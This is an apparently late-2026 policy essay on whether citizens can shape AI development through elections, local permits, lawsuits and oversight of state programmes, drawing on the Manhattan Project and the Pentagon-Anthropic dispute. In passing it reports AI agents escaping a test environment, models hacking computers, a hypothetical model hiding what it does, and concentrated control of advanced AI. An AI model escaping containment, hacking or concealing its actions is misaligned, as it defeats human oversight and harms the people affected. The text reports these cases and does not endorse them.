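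AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper sent both contenders a letter asking for their AI plans. He suggested independent evaluations and perhaps a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control (Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Within days one contender, Chris Van Hollen, released a plan that includes mandatory evaluations and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

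Van Hollen's plan would still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the number usually needed to end debate on a bill. If a bill did pass, President Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. A voter who chose a Democrat in 2026 because of AI may therefore get hearings in 2027 but no law before the next presidential election.

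### Does policy follow public opinion?

The best-known study of whose preferences shape federal policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. For each proposal, they estimated how many middle-income and affluent Americans supported it, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

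Policy changes that middle-income Americans favored were more likely to be adopted, but this relationship almost vanished when Gilens and Page controlled for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. With these controls, going from the lowest to the highest level of middle-income support raised a policy's chance of adoption by only about three percentage points, compared with 76 points for affluent support and 56 for interest-group support. Newspapers reported the study as showing that America was an oligarchy.

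Critics objected that the two income groups usually want the same thing. The regression Gilens and Page used can separate the groups' influence only where their support differs, and small errors in the survey data can then make it attribute most of the influence to one group. In simulations by the political scientist Omar Bashir, this kind of model greatly underestimated the influence of middle-income people.

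In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted how often middle-income and affluent people got the policy outcomes they preferred. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their preferred outcome 53% of the time and the middle 47%, or about 98 cases to 87. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

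The near-even split does not prove that middle-income people have influence. If the government had ignored both groups, each might also have won about half of their disagreements by chance. In the other 90% of cases, where the two groups agree, Gilens and Page call it "democracy by coincidence" when people get what they want only because the rich want it too. Under the strict definition of influence as a changed decision, neither side has settled how much influence ordinary voters have, but the critics did show that the original data cannot support the claim that they have none.

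The two sides argue less about how hard it is to make any change. In Gilens and Page's data, a change that 80% of the public supported happened only about 43% of the time. This bias towards inaction helps explain the AI cases. Voters opposed the ban on state AI laws, and their side only had to stop a bill, while supporters of SB 1047 needed a new law, which one governor could block.

The attention an issue gets also affects whether policy follows public opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and policy on 39 subjects in all 50 states. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on subjects that got a lot of attention. This suggests that AI's rise from a low rank among voters' concerns could affect policy more than another few points of support for regulation.

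The AI industry is divided over regulation, which gives campaigners for regulation an advantage that few popular causes have. Anthropic paid for a response to Leading the Future that ordinary supporters could hardly have afforded. Relying on that money makes campaigners dependent on a company whose interests may differ from theirs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires it to publish its safety plans, but it is unlikely to pay for a campaign to halt its own work.

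### Europe's delay and Britain's missing bill

The European Union, unlike Congress, passed a comprehensive AI law. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The elected European Parliament added some in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide public attention to the subject. France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect their own AI companies, argued for voluntary codes instead. The final text kept binding duties for general-purpose models, and the Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

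The Parliament's additions show that elected politicians can strengthen an AI law over the objections of powerful governments. They are weaker evidence of voters' influence, since few Europeans had voted for their representative on the basis of AI policy.

Companies kept lobbying after the EU's AI Act passed. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to wait until December 2027. Until then, applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects will not have the protection that the Parliament approved in 2024. The original vote was front-page news across Europe, but a changed date in a long legal text attracts far less attention.

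In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won a large majority, so it could have passed a bill without votes from other parties. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of the British public said laws would make them more comfortable with AI.

Ministers repeatedly postponed the bill, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration, and had not introduced it by late 2026. A British government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so it could delay the bill without a vote. Someone who voted Labour because of that promise can complain to their member of Parliament, but may have to wait until 2029 to vote against the government.

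## Local permits and lawsuits

An American town council can refuse a data centre in one evening, while voters may have to wait years to punish a broken promise on AI. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which hold thousands of specialised chips. Each one needs land, a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling, and local or state bodies control access to all three. Officials must rezone farmland before a company can build on it, although the company can rewrite the rules for its models without asking anybody.

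People can also sue. A court has to consider a valid claim from a single injured person, even if it has no political or public support.

### Where residents can stop a data centre

A typical American project needs most of the decisions below, although the order and the rules vary from state to state.

| Step | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the land | The developer and the owner | Very little, since they may not know about it |
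| Rezoning or a special permit | A planning commission advises, then the elected council votes | Testify and lobby; the council can refuse or set conditions, and some places allow a referendum |
| Water supply | The city or a water district | Press it to refuse or limit the supply |
| Tax breaks | The council, county or state | Oppose them, which may make the site unprofitable |
| Air permit for generators | A state or county agency | Send comments, though the agency must usually approve a plan that meets its limits |
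| Electricity contract and new power lines | The state utility regulator | Join the case, often through a consumer advocate, and argue about who pays |
| Building permit | Municipal staff | Almost nothing, because staff only check the plans against the rules |

The rezoning vote is usually residents' best chance to influence a data-centre project. Council members have wide discretion, a refusal is binding, and residents can vote them out. If the council approves the rezoning, residents can still sue over procedural mistakes. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a huge data-centre campus in Prince William County because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing.

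Some developers do not need a rezoning. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed a large training cluster in an empty appliance factory in Memphis. Residents' main opportunity to object came later, when the county considered an air permit for the site's gas turbines. Many objected to the pollution, but the county granted the permit in July 2025.

Developers often ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may learn of a project only weeks before the vote. Opponents have begun to organise earlier. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, reports that a $3 billion project in Appomattox County, Virginia, met resistance before the developer had reached the permit stage.

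### Counting blocked projects

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites a third-quarter count by another organisation, Relae.

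| Quarter of 2026 | What the count includes | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae's count leaves out delays, so it does not show that opposition collapsed over the summer. In Data Center Watch's first count, which ran to March 2025, delayed projects made up about 70% of the total value. Relae found 16 cancellations, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Some of those five projects may have had money or power problems that the developers did not disclose.

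The dollar figures measure investments that developers had planned, not money they had spent. Data Center Watch also sells reports on political risk, so it benefits if the risk looks large. On the other hand, neither count can include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

Opposition has also become better organised. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 opposition groups across 49 states. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria early in 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. By September, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who had weakened the state's AI safety bill nine months earlier, had launched the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that some governments now adopt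 restrictions before any developer has applied, and Cleveland has paused new stand-alone data centres. In November, 40 local ballot measures went against AI data centres.

### Tucson and Saline Township

In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure planned a data centre called Project Blue on 290 acres outside the desert city of Tucson, Arizona. The county had agreed to sell the land and rezone it, but the developer also wanted the city to annex the site and supply it with water. Hundreds of residents objected at public meetings, and on 6 August the city council voted 7–0 against annexation. City staff had been negotiating the deal with the developer, so the vote is good evidence that residents changed the outcome.

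However, Beale kept the site. It switched to an air-cooled design that did not need the city's water, and in December Arizona's utility regulator approved its electricity contract. Residents had protected their water supply, but air cooling generally uses more electricity, and the regulator's commissioners are elected statewide.

Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, failed to stop a data centre even though their elected board sided with them. The developer Related Digital wanted to build the 1.4-gigawatt facility on farmland for OpenAI and Oracle. That capacity is about as much electricity as 1.1 million American homes use. In September 2025 the board refused to rezone the land. The developer and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The small township could hardly afford to lose the case, and in October it settled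 and let the project proceed.

The settlement included about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes, or 0.2% of the $7 billion that the state's governor said the project would bring in. According to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, other developers have also started to fight back and have won some cases.

### A site, a price or the national pace

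Rejecting a data centre may only move it elsewhere, which satisfies residents who oppose the site but not people who want to slow AI. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Three months later the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more data centres for the company.

Opponents have had a more lasting effect on who pays. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator required new data centres in one company's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Without this rule, households might have had to pay for power lines that nobody needed. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the lost requests were probably speculative, which is another reason to distrust large totals of blocked projects.

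Suppose a company needs one new campus and applies in three counties. Two refuse and the third agrees. A count of blocked projects would include two, worth several billion dollars, even though the company would build everything it had planned and lose only the time and money it spent on the failed applications.

Local refusals slow AI nationally only when good sites with enough power run short. That may be starting to happen, since a statewide moratorium keeps developers from moving to the next county, though they can still try another state or country. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on AI. The projects cancelled in the third quarter would have cost a tenth of that, spread over several years. In November, several leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, which would close off the other states, but President Trump could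 veto it.

### Objections to the building and objections to AI

The 59% of Americans who oppose an AI data centre in their own community may have very different reasons. Asking what offer would satisfy them is one way to distinguish those reasons. A developer can build a wall to reduce the noise, cool the chips with air or pay for its own power lines. Someone worried about their electricity bill might then support the project, but someone who thinks AI will take their job or escape human control would still oppose it.

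Under zoning law, a council must usually base its permit decision on the effects of the proposed land use, such as traffic, noise and water consumption. If it refused a permit because the tenant might build a dangerous AI model, the developer could probably overturn the refusal in court. Residents who fear AI therefore have good reason to raise the same objections as residents worried only about local effects, and the official record may understate how many people object to the technology itself.

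Campaigners for a pause in AI development could also overcount their allies by including all of the hundreds of local groups that oppose data centers. Some of those groups would disband if the developer chose another town, and the data centers they oppose might serve banks and video streaming as well as AI.

### What a citizen needs to sue

People who object to AI itself can make that argument more openly in court, if a judge will hear it. They need standing, meaning a harm of their own. In federal court, that harm must be concrete, actual or imminent, caused by the defendant, and something a judge can remedy. They also need a legal wrong, because many harmful acts are lawful. Finally, they need a remedy the court has the power to order, such as compensation or an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something).

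Suppose an AI agent breaks into a dentist's computers and deletes her patients' records. She has lost money, hacking is illegal, and a court can order compensation. If her neighbour sued because he fears that AI will wipe out humanity, a federal judge would probably dismiss his case without deciding whether he was right. The harm he fears may be far worse, but he shares the danger with everyone else, cannot say when it will arrive, and can't point to a law against building a risky model.

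### Users who were harmed

Lawsuits by the families of harmed users have helped to change products. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had designed a dangerous product and offered it to children. The company announced new protections for minors the same day.

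In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for everyone under 18. It agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026.

Garcia's suit was one of several pressures on the company. By October 2025, more families had sued, federal regulators had opened an inquiry, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators had proposed banning minors from using them. But Garcia's suit came before the others, and it gave the company a financial reason to act, which a petition would not have done. The change also protected children whose parents had never heard of the case.

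State officials are now citing similar harms in lawsuits that seek control over the pace of AI development. They sue on behalf of the public, so they do not need to show a personal loss. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, seeking a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

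After Florida requested a court order in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The escape probably explains the pause better than Florida's request does, although the request also gave OpenAI a reason to look careful. OpenAI told Florida that safety rules should apply to the whole industry, not to one company.

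### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco, seeking an order to stop them from developing more advanced models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names the other plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

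*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the non-profits say they were injured because the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This argument would probably fail in federal court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of doctors opposed to an abortion drug could not "spend its way into standing." But a year earlier, California's highest court let a medical association sue Aetna after the association diverted staff time to fight one of the insurer's policies. This difference gave the non-profits a strong reason to choose a state court.

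Their legal wrong comes from California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- building AI that repeatedly improves itself
- trying to create artificial general intelligence, or something smarter still
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
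- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain

The claim about hacking is the strongest, because hacking is already a crime and the complaint cites recent incidents. The first two claims are much harder to prove, since no law forbids a company to develop general intelligence. The groups argue that this work is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. They quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going very badly at about one in four. Such statements suggest that the companies knew of a serious danger, but they do not show which model would cause it or when. A judge would want to know both before ordering a halt.

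The companies had filed no response by 13 November, and no court had ruled. They will probably argue that the harm is speculative and that elected legislators should decide how fast a whole industry develops. California judges can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The non-profits argue that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable, and they can point out that Congress has passed no law on the subject. A judge who accepted only part of the non-profits' case could order the companies to prevent hacking but let them keep training new models.

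### The lawsuit against a slowdown

Two months earlier, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued because they feared that AI companies would slow down together. They filed the case in federal court on 18 September on behalf of all paying subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers claimed that this was an illegal agreement to restrain competition (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

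Subscribers can show standing more easily than the non-profits, because they have paid for a product that they say will be worth less. Suppose slower progress reduces the value of a subscription by $2 a month. One subscriber would lose $24 a year, too little to pay a lawyer for an hour, but ten million would lose $240 million, which antitrust law would triple to $720 million in damages. That is far more than the highest estimate of what the QuitGPT boycott cost OpenAI.

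The subscribers must still prove that an agreement existed. Companies can share an opinion, and even state it on the same day, without agreeing to act on it. The subscribers reply that Amodei made a public offer and his rivals accepted it. The subscribers must also show that a slowdown has reduced, or soon will reduce, the value of what they buy. They concede that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation.

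A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition is harmful. Companies can share safety research or agree on tests more easily than they can agree to delay products. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already gives them several ways to cooperate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law is enough or companies need clearer guidance from regulators.

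The companies disagreed about whether they needed an exemption. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also ruled out an exemption.

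The subscribers' case was at an early stage in mid-November, and the court had not ruled on whether the agreement existed or was illegal. But the threat of triple damages could discourage companies from coordinating even before a verdict. The four subscribers' lawsuit might then help keep AI development fast, although most American adults surveyed by Pew said it was already too fast. A company could still slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers to rivals that did not.

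## A state-run AI programme: who could hold it to account

A government that ran the leading AI programme could slow it down without facing an antitrust suit or losing customers to a rival. It could also speed the programme up, keep it secret or use it against its own citizens. Voters could not give the programme's staff orders, so their influence would depend on legislators, auditors and judges.

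### From the ballot box to the laboratory

In the United States, a state-run AI programme would be subject to several checks, though secrecy weakens all of them. Voters choose Congress and the president. Congress sets the budget of the agency running the programme. The president nominates the agency's head, and the Senate can reject the nominee. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the agency's own inspector general both audit the agency. Judges can stop unlawful acts, and anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act.

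| Check | Open programme | Classified programme |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Can judge the programme at the next election | May not know it exists |
| Legislature | Any member can ask questions at a public hearing | A few members receive briefings and may not repeat them |
| Budget | Congress can cut a named item | The money sits in a secret annex or under a vague heading |
| Agency head | Testifies in public | Testifies behind closed doors |
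| Auditors | Publish their findings | Need security clearances and publish little |
| Courts | People can sue over a harm they can prove | People may be unable to prove the harm, and the government can invoke state secrets |
| Freedom of information | The agency must release records unless an exemption applies | Properly classified records are exempt |

For its most sensitive programmes, the Pentagon may brief only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee. They can object in private or try to block the money, but they cannot tell voters why. Outsiders are unlikely to succeed in court. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer had no standing to demand the CIA's accounts. In 2013 it ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance also lacked standing, because they could not show that the government had monitored them.

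Suppose testers at a state laboratory find that its newest model sometimes hides what it is doing, and the director wants to give it to other agencies anyway. In an open programme, a tester could warn a senator, who could question the director in public the following week. In a classified one, the tester could tell the inspector general or a cleared member of Congress, but would risk prison by telling a newspaper. If the few people who heard the warning sided with the director, it would go no further.

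### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the closest precedent for a secret state programme in a powerful new technology. It spent about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. By the end of 1944, officials had briefed seven of the 531 members of Congress. The money appeared under Army headings such as "expediting production", and most of the other members voted for it without knowing its purpose.

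Senator Harry Truman came close to finding out about the atomic bomb in 1943, when staff on his committee investigating waste in war spending began asking about an enormous plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave it alone, and he did. Americans voted in the November 1944 presidential election without knowing about the bomb. Truman became vice president but received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

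The people who built the bomb had little more influence than the voters. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition, and Truman apparently never saw it.

The government had a strong reason for secrecy, since it feared that Germany was building a bomb too. Most Americans might well have approved of the project if they had known about it, but nobody asked them, so their approval could not have affected it.

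The money was easy to hide because it came to less than 1% of what the country spent on the war. Spending on a leading AI programme would be harder to hide. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, compared with an American defence budget of about $1 trillion. However, a government could still hide what its models were able to do.

### The fight over atomic energy, 1945–46

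The public learned of the Manhattan Project after the bombing of Hiroshima, and a dispute began over who should control atomic energy. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, introduced in Congress in October 1945. The bill would have created a part-time commission, allowed serving military officers to sit on it, and imposed heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee planned only one day of hearings.

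Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos objected. They formed associations, lobbied in Washington and enlisted unions, churches and women's groups to spread their case. The committee reopened its hearings for another day, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. An amendment in March 1946 would have given a military board broad powers of review, but protests helped persuade senators to confine the board to military uses of atomic energy.

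Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners, whom the Senate had to confirm, and created a joint committee of Congress to watch them.

| | May-Johnson bill | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time, and officers could serve | Full-time civilians |
| Military's role | Could hold the top posts | A liaison committee on military uses |
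| Oversight in Congress | No special committee | A joint committee of both chambers |

The two texts are good evidence that outside pressure changed the law. Most of that pressure came from scientists, who had expert knowledge and public prestige. Ordinary people made the lobbying harder to ignore, but few of them could have drafted an alternative.

They also won less than "civilian control" suggests. The same act made information about the design of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In the autumn of 1949, officials debated in secret whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the commission's scientific advisers opposed. Neither voters nor most of Congress had taken part in the decision when Truman announced in January 1950 that the work would go ahead.

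The timing may be the most worrying part of this precedent for transformative AI. The public debate began after the programme had succeeded and the government had used the bomb twice. Opponents of military control could still win because the Army had no means of holding on to power against Congress, but a group with sole control of very advanced AI might have the means to do so.

### The Genesis Mission and Apertus

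Today's state AI programmes are much smaller and more open. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories into a platform for AI research. Switzerland's Apertus, released two months earlier, is a language model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built as a public alternative to commercial ones.

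| | Genesis Mission | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The president, by executive order | Publicly funded universities |
| Public input | No public vote or assembly; the department later invited written comments on partnerships | A small sample of Swiss residents gave their views on the model's charter of values |
| What outsiders can inspect | Whatever the department chooses to publish, within secrecy law | The model, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data |
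| Who received a say over pace | Officials and their partners | The developers |

Congress had voted $150 million in 2025 for AI models based on the laboratories' data, so the Genesis Mission had some legislative support. But the executive order required annual reports to the president, not to the public. The invitation to comment was mainly of interest to companies and laboratories that might become partners.

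Apertus is far easier to inspect than a classified model, but its openness did not give the Swiss public much more influence. The developers wrote its charter, and the residents who responded did not get to decide whether the model was built. Swiss citizens can force a referendum on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures, but no new law created Apertus. Outsiders who dislike Apertus can at least modify it, which they cannot do with a classified model.

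### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

A government can also seek control over a company's AI without owning it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

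Much of what is known about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its records. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", then gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security, declaring the company a "supply chain risk" and cutting it off from the government. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply it without the restrictions.

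Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI signed its own deal that night, which drew many more people into the QuitGPT boycott.

Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just described Anthropic as a hostile company whose technology posed an unacceptable threat.

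Congress had a formal role because the law requires the Pentagon to explain such a designation to the relevant committees. Hegseth sent the committees letters, but he did not describe in them which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The Pentagon could lawfully exclude a company only if no milder measure was reasonably available.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Judge Rita Lin noted that the ban on federal use would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

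The appeals court in Washington was more deferential, declining on 8 April to suspend the designation while it heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges' interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. MeriTalk reports that the court saw no evidence that the dispute had chilled Anthropic's speech in the meantime.

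The government meanwhile wanted Mythos, the model with powerful hacking abilities that Anthropic announced on 7 April. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. In June the Pentagon nevertheless upheld the designation (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026). By September the administration was openly divided. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

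On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk under the law | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate one |
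| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, it received prompt notice and could respond |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. One law refers to "any person" and the other to "an adversary", and an American supplier fits the first term more easily. The majority in Washington also decided that to "manipulate" a system can mean to control it without bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns that an openly stated licence condition could now make a supplier a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson made much the same objection in her dissent.

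The judges also saw the technology differently. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin accepted that description but pointed out that the government had conceded it was true of every other AI model. She found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority in Washington relied more on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. In one case, health officials had been using the ordinary commercial version.

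On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not decided by late November, and Anthropic remained shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

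The public learned far more from Anthropic's case against the Pentagon than it would have from a dispute inside a state programme. A government laboratory could not have sued the Pentagon, and its director could have been dismissed for refusing. Anthropic had money, lawyers and a reason to make its emails public. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired military officers.

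### Should a company be able to refuse?

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Sam Altman defended OpenAI's deal on similar grounds, saying elected governments should have more power than unelected companies. Voters can replace a president but not the people who run Anthropic.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) takes a narrower position for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier providing essential technology while keeping some control over its lawful use, because commanders would then have to wonder whether the system would work in the middle of an operation.

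Amodei justified the weapons restriction by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to decide whom to kill. A supplier knows more than most customers about where its product fails. He justified the surveillance restriction by arguing that the law had not kept up with AI. Officials can lawfully buy location records from data brokers, for example, and AI could combine millions of them into detailed profiles. Legislators wrote the existing rules when no agency had enough staff to do that.

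A promise to stay within the law also depends on who interprets the law. From 2006, a secret court let the National Security Agency collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme had never been lawful. During those nine years, the government would have considered the programme covered by a contract for "all lawful uses".

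Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, has the best reply to Amodei. He argues that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that a supplier with a say in those decisions is making military policy. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, concedes that this could be a good reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but denies that it makes refusal undemocratic. He says people in a democracy can decline to work on projects they oppose without the state crushing them, unlike in China or North Korea.

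Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' restrictions on military use as to oppose them. The poll weakens the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, but it is a poor basis for a right to refuse, because Anthropic would presumably have kept its restrictions even if more respondents had opposed them than supported them, and the public could not have overruled the company.

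A company's refusal is easiest to defend when the government can turn to another supplier. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes AI models as increasingly interchangeable, with users preferring the best one to lower-ranked models only about six times in ten. Anthropic's refusal therefore hindered the Pentagon little, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours. But the government's interest in Mythos a month later suggests that models are not always interchangeable. If one company had a long lead in transformative AI, its refusal would come much closer to a veto over the state.

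Sanders and Schneier think Amodei was mostly posturing, because a reputation for ethics attracts customers and Anthropic knew what military work would involve when it took it on. They think the Pentagon will naturally seek as much power as the law allows. They argue that if the public objects to mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, it should press for laws that forbid them and for stronger protection for companies that do business with the government.

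Such a law would bind every supplier and every future secretary of war, whereas Anthropic's terms bound only its own customers. But passing it could take a long time. Congress took two years after Snowden's leak to end the bulk collection of phone records. A company's refusal can delay a harmful use in the meantime, as long as its competitors refuse too.

### One project or several

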